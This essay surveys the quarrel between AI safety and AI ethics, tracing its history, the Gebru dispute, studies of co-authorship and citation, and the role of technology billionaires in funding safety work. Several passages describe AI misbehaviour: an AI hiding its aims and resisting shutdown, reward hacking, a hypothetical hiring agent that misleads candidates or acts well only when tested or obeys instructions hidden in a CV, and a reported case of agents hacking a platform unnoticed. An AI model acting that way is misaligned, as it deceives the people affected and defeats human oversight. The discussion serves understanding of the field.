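# How AI safety's reliance on technology billionaires shaped AI ethics researchers' hostility toward it

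## What are AI safety and AI ethics, and what do they quarrel about?

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who study the harms of artificial intelligence. People in AI safety worry mainly about loss of control, misuse and catastrophe from highly capable AI. People in AI ethics work mainly on discrimination, labour, surveillance, accountability and power in the AI that companies and governments build and deploy. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went on leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, had thought the two names were more or less synonymous until he learned that the communities "despise each other" (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

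AI safety developed with money and allies from Silicon Valley, and many AI ethics researchers hold that history against it. People disagree about how much of the researchers' hostility this history explains.

### AI safety

Worry about machines escaping control is about as old as computing. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to early cybernetics and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. The present community is younger. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and much of the early argument about AI risk took place among the rationalists, a community centered on him and the online forum LessWrong. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the best-known thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips sacrifices everything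 else to that end. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.

Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, sets out its core argument. People will be able to build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to gain power, possibly soon. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so the machine will not care about human welfare unless its builders manage to make it care. Almost any goal also gives a capable system reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to stop anyone from editing its goals. It might hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Alignment is the problem of making its goals match human values. The argument often starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed AI system able to match people across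 most intellectual tasks, though some critics doubt that the idea is coherent. Safety researchers fear that such a system would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The philosophy became an engineering programme in 2016 with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) treat it as the field's first technical agenda. The 2016 paper named five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend), supervising work that people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and failure when conditions differ from those in training. Safety researchers now attack models to find their weak points, test them for dangerous abilities, and try to understand their internal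 computations (mechanistic interpretability).

Effective altruism (EA) and longtermism also shaped who joined AI safety. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it began largely with causes such as malaria nets and deworming. Longtermism grew out of EA and holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. If the future could hold an enormous number of people, even slightly lowering the chance of extinction looks very valuable, so AI becomes a higher priority. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) describes how people used career advice, web forums, forecasts, papers and prize competitions to spread these ideas and build a field around them.

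Much of the AI safety field is outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a cluster of non-profits, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the model-testing group METR, alongside the AI companies' own safety teams, with close social ties and shared donors. Transformer discloses an interest here, as its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a leading EA-linked grantmaker. AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference, and its researchers post preprints or write on LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum, where they get replies within days.

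### AI ethics

AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies shape their technologies. It gained momentum when systems already in use began to do visible harm. A common example is software that sets a lower credit limit for a woman than for a man with the same qualifications.

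Roytburg and Miller sort work in AI ethics under fairness, accountability and transparency. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models. Accountability researchers ask which person or institution should be held responsible when a system does harm, and transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. The question of whose values and interests a system represents underlies all three. Researchers use formal measures of fairness, audits, standard documentation for datasets and models, interviews, and design work with affected communities.

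The main venues for AI ethics research are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018. The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute are among the field's best-known organisations. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

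People often call the gap between the two communities a schism. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI safety, objected to the word in a 2023 essay that OODA Loop excerpted, because a schism splits something that was once whole and these communities were never one. Their separate founders, venues and vocabularies support her view. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) finds that the fields share some roots in technology ethics and safety engineering, but it also describes them as taking shape separately from the mid-2010s.

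### One hiring agent, inspected twice

Suppose a large employer hands its recruitment to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agent sifts applications, writes to candidates and draws up the shortlist.

An AI ethics researcher would probably begin with the people the hiring agent rejects, and ask whether women, disabled applicants or members of ethnic minorities reach the shortlist less often than others with similar records. The researcher would also ask whether the agent learned past managers' prejudices from the employer's past hires, and whether rejected applicants can find out why they were rejected and appeal. To answer these questions, the researcher would audit real decisions, broken down by group, and interview applicants and recruiters. The researcher might then recommend an independent audit, published documentation, a route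 of appeal and a say for applicants in the design, or might advise the employer to leave the job to people.

A safety researcher would more likely start by asking what goal the agent is actually pursuing and what it could do when no one is watching. If the employer rewards it for filling posts fast, it may learn to mislead candidates about the work. It may behave well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. An applicant might take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a CV. The researcher would look for evidence by running trials designed to provoke bad behaviour and by inspecting the model's internals. They would advise the employer to narrow the agent's permissions, monitor it constantly, require human sign-off on important steps, and upgrade to a more powerful version only after it had passed harder tests.

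The example is invented, but the two fields do differ in emphasis. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They found that ethics researchers focus more on what happens when people interact with AI agents, while safety researchers focus more on what agents do on their own or to one another. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between justice and control. An ethics researcher sees an institution reproducing old inequalities through a machine where a safety researcher sees a badly specified objective.

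People also disagree about what counts as evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across the wider field and interviewed 17. Technical specialists tended to value research with human subjects less and to work across disciplines less often. This is only indirect evidence about the two communities, because the survey grouped people by type of research, not allegiance, and several of the technical interviewees themselves complained that the field reduces complicated harms to a single score.

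The two inspections would still overlap a good deal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that some kinds of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its answer as well as on the answer, so a tool for examining a model's internals would help both researchers.

### Why the names mislead

According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing before alignment researchers adopted the phrase. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition that includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including harm from bias, privacy violations and misinformation. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but in practice those researchers often treat work on bias as marginal or as another field's job.

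Policymakers have the same difficulty. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill meant to prevent mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang considers "safety for whom?" the useful question.

"Ethics" is no better as a label. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe in *Views on AI aren't binary* that longtermism and effective altruism are themselves positions in moral philosophy, so the name credits only one side with a subject that both are arguing about. They also reject calling the two agendas "near term" and "long term", because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and "short term" can make those who work on it sound short-sighted. Häggström would also drop the terms, but because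 many experts now expect the critical breakthrough within years. The meaning of "alignment" has shifted too. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, one safety researcher recalls a colleague who claimed to do alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse.

The names also don't sort people cleanly. Among authors with at least two relevant papers in the conference proceedings that Roytburg and Miller examined, about half had used both vocabularies in their work. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped launch modern AI, ranks the threat from superhuman machines above bias and discrimination, but he also thinks that those "need to be confronted urgently". He belongs to AI safety without having come from effective altruism. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) even lists "safetyists" and effective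 altruists separately, on the grounds that the altruists mostly provide the money. That distinction is hard to maintain, since the same guide puts Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, among the altruists. It also lists accelerationists, who want AI built faster; right-wing populists, who distrust the technology companies; and a school that regards AI as a normal technology and rejects predictions of both utopia and doom.

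### The charges, and what "hostility" covers

AI ethics researchers make many complaints about AI safety. Three of them bear most directly on its dependence on rich technologists:

- AI safety is elite. Critics see a closed circle, drawn largely from highly educated white men at prestigious universities, that claims to speak for humanity. In one version that Bristow and colleagues quote, such people are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".
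- AI safety is speculative. Its members, critics argue, put probabilities on catastrophe without evidence and cannot explain how the catastrophe would come about. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".
- AI safety serves the industry. Talk of world-ending machines advertises the machines, on this view, and helps companies recruit. The distraction argument belongs here as well: the claim that attention to existential risk draws money, talent and regulation away from present harms.

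One of these charges can be true even if another is false, since rich people can be right about a danger and a company can profit from a true warning. Texas Public Radio reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in 2026 without alerting any human. That weakens the second charge by making loss of control a present harm as well as a predicted one, though it does not establish a risk of extinction.

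Many safety researchers, in turn, regarded the ethics work at big AI companies as glorified public relations, according to Vox's 2022 article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. Others find calls for justice too vague for engineers to act on, or say that ethics researchers mock the idea of catastrophe instead of rebutting it.

"Hostility" can mean published criticism, refusal to collaborate or personal contempt, and each needs different evidence. Published criticism is the easiest to document, and much of it is ordinary scholarship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "radical confrontation" only for active attempts to discredit the other side, and found it in only 32 papers. Refusal to collaborate is harder to establish. They define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scoring also includes any paper that never mentions the other field, and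 a specialist in image recognition may have had no reason to mention it. Aaronson's joke was about personal contempt, which is also what Vox meant by two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Such contempt appears in social media posts, interviews and private talk, so a count of papers will mostly miss it.

There are several competing explanations for the quarrel. Many critics point first to funding and networks. In their view, patronage from rich individuals, which brings money, contacts and standing, made AI safety look like an arm of the industry. A second explanation is who the safety people were and how some of them behaved. The two sides may also disagree on substance, and Bristow and colleagues trace the quarrel partly to different views of how likely AI is to escape control. Häggström gives most weight to competition, real or perceived, for attention and resources.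 These causes are difficult to separate, because background can shape belief and money can buy attention. Bristow and colleagues, for example, suspect that the two sides' values differ partly because their members' backgrounds and privileges do. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) accepts that financial interests and competitive drives contribute to the divide but rejects the idea that they alone cause it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that private funding and other political and economic pressures may be the main drivers of the harshest confrontation, but they did not test this.

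## When did the hostility appear, and how widespread is it?

AI ethics researchers were publicly dismissing the fear of machines escaping human control by 2016, well before the open letters of 2023 made the dispute famous. Most of these early remarks were brief and aimed at the AI field as a whole. Most sustained criticism of AI safety as a movement, with its own ideology and rich backers, came from about 2022 onward.

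### 2014 to 2019: a complaint about the whole field

AI ethics barely existed as a field before 2014. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how it grew around an annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which first met that year. The organisers struggled to convince colleagues there was anything to discuss. One of them, Moritz Hardt, recalled, "People thought it was silly to work on this."

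Rich people were much more receptive to fears of superintelligent machines. In December 2015 Elon Musk and other technology figures announced OpenAI, then a non-profit, with a promise of a billion dollars. In Splinter's *What we need Elon Musk's billion-dollar AI non-profit to actually do*, a reporter objected that a small and not very diverse group would decide what OpenAI released. Every announced backer except Jessica Livingston, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was a man, and some of them had a financial interest in AI. The reporter wasn't an ethics researcher, but the objection already combined concerns about the backers' money and their demographics.

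Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who later co-founded AI Now, made a similar connection in June 2016 in her *New York Times* essay "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", which is among the earliest prominent statements of the distraction argument. She noted that warnings from Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and argued that the worry distracted from discrimination that algorithms were already causing. She also suggested that affluent white men might fear a superior machine most because they had little else to fear from AI. The essay outlines most of the later charges against AI safety, though it is mainly about biased software.

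Timnit Gebru's first known remark on the subject came that December, when she was a graduate student at Stanford. She had just returned from the field's main conference, in Barcelona, where she had counted six other Black people. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) puts attendance above 5,500; Simonite gives 8,500. On her first night home she wrote on Facebook, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world." She was worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers, and about a technology that would benefit a few people and harm many.

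That post is better evidence of indifference than of hostility, though people sometimes read it as the start of the feud. Gebru mentioned a machine takeover only to set it aside, and she criticised the people who build AI whether or not they worried about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, who later led an ethics team with her at Google, criticised the same people in 2016 when she told Bloomberg that AI had a "sea of dudes" problem. She estimated that she had worked with hundreds of men and about ten women over five years.

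Over the next few years, ethics researchers fought their most visible battles with companies that sold AI products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru published tests showing that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph was nearly perfect on white men but often wrong about Black women. IBM and Microsoft responded contritely. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji reported similar faults in an Amazon service, an Amazon executive publicly attacked the work, and Mitchell and Gebru answered him in an open letter signed by 25 researchers. In Metz's account, the argument was about police use of face recognition and who gets to test a company's products, and AI safety played no part in it.

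### December 2020: Gebru leaves Google

In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw a paper from a conference or take her name and her Google colleagues' names off it. The paper surveyed the known faults of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google already used one in its search engine. Gebru and her co-authors had cleared the paper through the company's usual internal review. According to Simonite, Kacholia was vague about the objections and sent Gebru's manager a list of criticisms of the paper that he could read to Gebru but not forward. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

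Gebru then sent two emails. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave after making arrangements for her team. The second went to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's best-known AI lab, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Platformer published this second email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. On 2 December, Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, adding that parts of the second email were inappropriate for a Google manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

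MIT Technology Review reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against what they called research censorship and retaliation. Mitchell used a script to collect notes from her work email on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, maintained that the paper had ignored relevant work, though he later apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's exit.

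In these accounts, no one from the AI safety community was a party to the dispute. Gebru's opponents were research managers and, she suspected, vice-presidents whose identity she never learned. The episode still matters to the later quarrel because it made Gebru famous well beyond her field and led her to found her own institute, where she could speak freely. It also confirmed her distrust of powerful technologists. She told MIT Technology Review that companies would not regulate themselves and that researchers needed an alternative to corporate and military funding. In a later interview with Time, she urged people to ask about the "ideological underpinning" of AI development. It is well established that her exit gave AI ethics a louder and more independent voice. Any claim that it also made ethics researchers more hostile to AI safety in particular is conjecture, because Gebru was already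 unimpressed in 2016 and most of her colleagues never described a change of mind.

### 2022 to 2026: the quarrel goes public

The two camps were on bad terms before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Vox had described their mutual dislike that August. The collapse disgraced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the best-known donor in EA and had funded work on AI risk. On 30 November, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, Gebru published an essay in *Wired* titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", which listed the movement's wealthy supporters. The collapse probably sharpened the criticism and certainly gave it a widely recognised example.

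In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Roytburg and Miller cite the wide support for the pause as a sign of common ground between safety and ethics. But Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote the language-model paper, rejected the letter within days. They objected that it focused on imagined future minds and ignored the companies already doing harm, and they attributed that focus to longtermism.

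On social media the tone was rougher, and showed contempt for people as well as disagreement with a policy. Gebru complained that after everything that had happened, an institute she said Musk had co-founded (he was an early donor, not a founder) got to "write a letter" about saving humanity, and that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had signed it and then blogged about existential risk. She told the field to "start by cleaning your own damn house" and stop giving a platform to people whose ideologies she considered a threat to the living.

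In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI made the front page of the *New York Times*. At the end of the month, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Between the two events, on 8 May, a group of women and non-binary people from what they called the global majority published Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They asked for a hearing and blamed technology companies' chief executives and publicists, who they said had long set the terms of press coverage while the harms fell on the signatories' own communities.

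Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) brings together several of these grievances. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until it was disbanded after Musk bought the company, was not surprised that "Doomers" tended to be white, male and well off. She argued that such people seldom suffer from inequality, so they suppose that the biggest danger is AI setting off a nuclear weapon. Gebru pointed out that Hinton, her former colleague, had not spoken up when Google forced her out. Hinton replied that he had never dealt with her at Google and had kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case. He had already told CNN that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. Resentment over a colleague's lack of support can be explained without reference to AI safety's donors.

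The criticism became more systematic after that. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on TESCREAL, their acronym for seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. Gebru explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that her main interest was "the eugenics angle" of the AGI movement; money was not what first drew her to the subject. In 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case to general readers in *The AI Con*, a book that treats people who predict AI doom and people who sell AI as two kinds of promoter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still called the divide persistent in 2026.

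The same few people appear repeatedly in this history. Gebru, Mitchell and Bender wrote the language-model paper together, and Hanna belonged to Gebru and Mitchell's team at Google. Reporters look for vivid critics and return to the ones they know, so even a dozen striking quotations don't show how widely the hostility is shared. The rest of the field could broadly agree with these critics or hardly care. Two studies of the research literature give some idea of which is more likely.

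### Who writes papers with whom

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller published a study of collaboration between the two fields. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard any that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors by the same rule, using all of each author's papers, and built a network linking any two people who had written together. They included only the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, so that the network wouldn't consist mostly of people with no links.

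Their main result is that 83.1% of the lines join two authors from the same camp. This proportion measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than either camp's because a line between the camps counts once in the total but lowers the figure for both. For every 100 such lines, the two camps' percentages imply about 277 lines within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 lines, or 83.1%, join authors from the same camp.

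However, this calculation works only if every author belongs to a camp, and under Roytburg and Miller's own rule 51% of these authors are mixed. The calculation either leaves out the mixed authors' collaborations or assigns each of those authors to one side. The 83.1% figure therefore fairly describes people who work only or mainly in one field, but it is not good evidence that four-fifths of all collaboration in the two fields stays within a camp.

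Some clustering would appear in any network, so Roytburg and Miller compared theirs with null models, which are copies of the network with one feature scrambled to show what the numbers would look like if that feature didn't matter. They ran two kinds 1,000 times each. A label shuffle keeps every co-authorship link in place and assigns the camp labels to authors at random. A degree-preserving rewiring gives each author the same number of co-authors but different ones. The real network was far more homophilous than either kind of null model. This establishes that people in each camp prefer to write with others in it, at least among the authors the calculation covers.

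The evidence of distance between the camps is weaker. Roytburg and Miller measured how often a chain of co-authors no more than five steps long connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Such a chain connects 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from within ethics. Much of the apparent distance must therefore come from the looseness of the ethics network, in which small groups work apart from one another. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average for pairs within a camp is no longer statistically significant.

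Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the camps, but the figure is still 52.9% when the camp labels are shuffled. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people having many co-authors, and the division into camps adds about five points. They find it telling that the share falls to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected people, but it also falls to zero in both null models.

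Low collaboration would be weak evidence of hostility even if all the numbers were reliable. People who work on speech recognition seldom write papers with people who work on robot arms, and no one takes that as a sign of hostility. The study's keywords also pick up many researchers who aren't involved in the dispute, since "hate speech" and "data privacy" count towards ethics and "jailbreaking" and "distributional shift" towards safety. The study leaves out the preprints and blog posts that AI safety relies on.

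### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured something closer to hostility in a study published in March 2026 and later revised. They examined 3,555 papers. The ethics half consists of the full proceedings of FAccT and AIES, and the safety half includes preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, so combining the two scores gives four modes.

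| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Of the 3,536 AI ethics and AI safety papers whose full text was available, 95.4% do not engage with the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention it, and most of the rest mention it only in passing. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics and six from safety. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but even among those that mention AI safety, only 5.5% are, while 4.8% try to bridge the two fields.

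Some of the confrontation is milder than the label suggests. In a 2022 paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give as an example, Raji and colleagues argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does. A safety researcher could answer this claim about evidence without taking offence. The confrontational papers also concentrate on a real intellectual dispute. About 37.5% deal with ways of teaching a machine what people want, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers, and many express doubt that a single target could represent values on which people disagree.

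The reliability of the counts depends on the model's scoring, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 drawn at random from those it had classed as disengaged. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and 1 means perfect agreement. It began at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Those values are respectable, but the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's, so the first pair of figures is the better guide to how hard the task is.

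A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out missed attacks. If just 1% of the papers the model classified as disengaged were in fact confrontational, that would be about 34 papers, more than the whole confrontational group. The true number of hostile papers could plausibly be double the reported number, but it is very unlikely to be twenty times as high. The broad finding that most research papers are disengaged and few are openly hostile therefore still holds.

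The two studies do not show that ethics researchers are mostly at peace with AI safety, because neither covers social media or the press, where most of the harshest statements from 2016 onwards appeared. They also don't record who paid for the research, so they can't show whether papers with particular funders attract more attacks. The most likely reading is that a small, prominent group of critics has argued with AI safety in public while most of their colleagues got on with other work. Finding out how many of those colleagues privately agree with the critics would require a survey of attitudes.

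## Who paid for AI safety?

From about 2016, most charitable funding for AI safety came from a few people who had made fortunes in software, the internet or cryptocurrency. Grant records and donor lists document this well. The technology industry's share of total funding is less certain, because it depends heavily on how one counts university research, government institutes and the AI companies' own safety staff.

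### The main donors

MIRI, which called itself the Singularity Institute until 2013, was small in its early years, and its biggest patron by far was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a longevity website, Thiel offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other donations and put up half of a $400,000 matching fund the next year. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from his foundation.

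Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford began in 2005 with money from James Martin, who had grown rich writing and consulting about computers. Martin gave the university about $100 million for a school to study the century's large problems, and Bostrom's institute was part of it. Martin's fortune also came from technology, but he was not a Silicon Valley figure and he gave through a university.

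The donors of the next decade were richer. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gave directly to MIRI and later set up regular grant rounds through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna became the field's steadiest large funders. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

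| Donor | Source of fortune | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin | Computing books and consultancy | Oxford school that housed the Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | About $100m to the whole school |
| Peter Thiel | PayPal | MIRI | From 2006 | $1.6m |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | MIRI | 2009 or later | $1.6m |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | Many groups, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | From 2019 | About $53m |
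| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook, Asana | Many groups, through Open Philanthropy | From about 2015 | About $336m by 2024 |
| Anonymous investor | Ethereum | MIRI | 2021 | $15.6m |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | Future of Life Institute | 2021 | $665m at the quoted price |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | MIRI | By 2026 | $5.4m |
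| Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues | FTX | Many groups, through the FTX Future Fund | February to August 2022 | About $32m |

The MIRI totals come from its own donor list, and most of the others come from public grant databases. Adding the amounts together would count some money twice, because funders also give to one another. Open Philanthropy, for example, has supplied a large part of the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that pays individuals to train or do research.

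At face value, Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute looks like the largest in the field's history. It was nominally worth roughly twice everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety, and far more than any other donor gave in 2021. But he gave it in a volatile cryptocurrency that the institute could hardly have sold at the quoted price, and the institute also works on risks other than AI.

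The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. Between February and August 2022 it granted $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, and $250,000 for a survey about when machines would outperform people. After FTX went bankrupt that November, many recipients had to return money they had received since mid-August.

MIRI's cryptocurrency funding extended well beyond FTX. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. At least eight made their money in technology companies or cryptocurrency, five of them in cryptocurrency alone. The largest of the twelve appears to be an anonymous Ethereum investor, whom MIRI places ahead of Open Philanthropy.

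### How concentrated was the money?

A fair estimate of the largest donor's share requires both that donor's gifts and the whole field's funding for a given year. The records seldom include both, so the figures below use the nearest year with usable data. Two of the four are little better than informed guesses.

| Period | Largest donor | Share of the money | From technology fortunes | Standing |
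|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Peter Thiel | About 30%, at MIRI only | At least 30% | Conjectural |
| 2017, standing in for 2016 | Open Philanthropy | At least half | At least half | Probable |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | About half; FTX nearly two-fifths | Nearly all philanthropy | Probable |
| 2024 to 2025 | Coefficient Giving | 14% to 23%, possibly more | Probably most | Conjectural |

The only source for 2010 is MIRI's cumulative donor list, which has no yearly breakdown. The named donors who have largely stopped giving contributed about $5.2 million, 31% of it from Thiel's foundation. His share in 2010 may have been higher, because many of the others first gave well after that year. But it may also have been lower, because the total excludes Tallinn, who is still an active donor, everyone who gave less than $5,000, and donations to Oxford, where Martin, not Thiel, was an important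 donor.

By 2017 the whole field was spending about $9 million a year, according to an estimate from the time. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI that year was worth $10 million a year, so the estimate must have left out most or all of it. Adding the grant brings the total to about $19 million and Open Philanthropy's share to at least 53%, before counting its other grants, such as $5.56 million for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. This could overstate Open Philanthropy's share, because OpenAI may have spent much of the grant on ordinary AI research.

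The 2022 figure includes about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, assuming it gave AI safety about as much that year as it did in 2023. FTX's fund added $32 million. Tallinn's fund probably gave around $6 million, since it gave out about $30 million of its $53 million in 2023. On these estimates, FTX was the second-largest funder in the only year its fund operated, which explains why its collapse was such a shock to the charities involved.

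These estimates cover philanthropy, and a count limited to philanthropists will naturally find that philanthropists paid. The wider tally for 2023 is a better test. Besides Open Philanthropy's $46 million and the $30 million from Tallinn's fund, it includes:

- about $32 million for safety staff at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, estimated from headcounts and salaries;
- $20 million in outside grants that OpenAI and an industry association announced;
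- $11 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and universities;
- about $6 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and individual donors.

On this count, Open Philanthropy supplied 32% of roughly $145 million. Technology fortunes and AI companies together supplied 88%.

The figure for universities is the least certain. Estimates of what they spend on AI safety without help from EA funders range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on whether general research on reliable or understandable AI counts. With the highest estimate, technology money's share of the total falls to 61%. The British government also announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. If all of that were counted in a single year, the share would fall below half even with the lowest estimate for universities. So technology money dominated the field until 2023 on almost any count, but since then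 its dominance has depended on whether government institutes count as "AI safety".

Even the NSF programme relied partly on private money, with Open Philanthropy supplying $5 million of its $20 million over two years. Transformer reports that federal agencies have otherwise had little interest in alignment research, so non-profits turn to donors who already fear advanced AI.

AI safety has had many small donors, and at times they have been important. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors since its founding, and Soares (2015), then its director, announced that 263 people had given $631,957 in that summer's fundraising drive, the institute's largest until then. But over MIRI's whole history, named donors who gave between $5,000 and $100,000 account for only about a tenth of the money on its donor list. Many small donors may also have worked in the technology industry themselves, as software engineers,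 but the list doesn't give their occupations.

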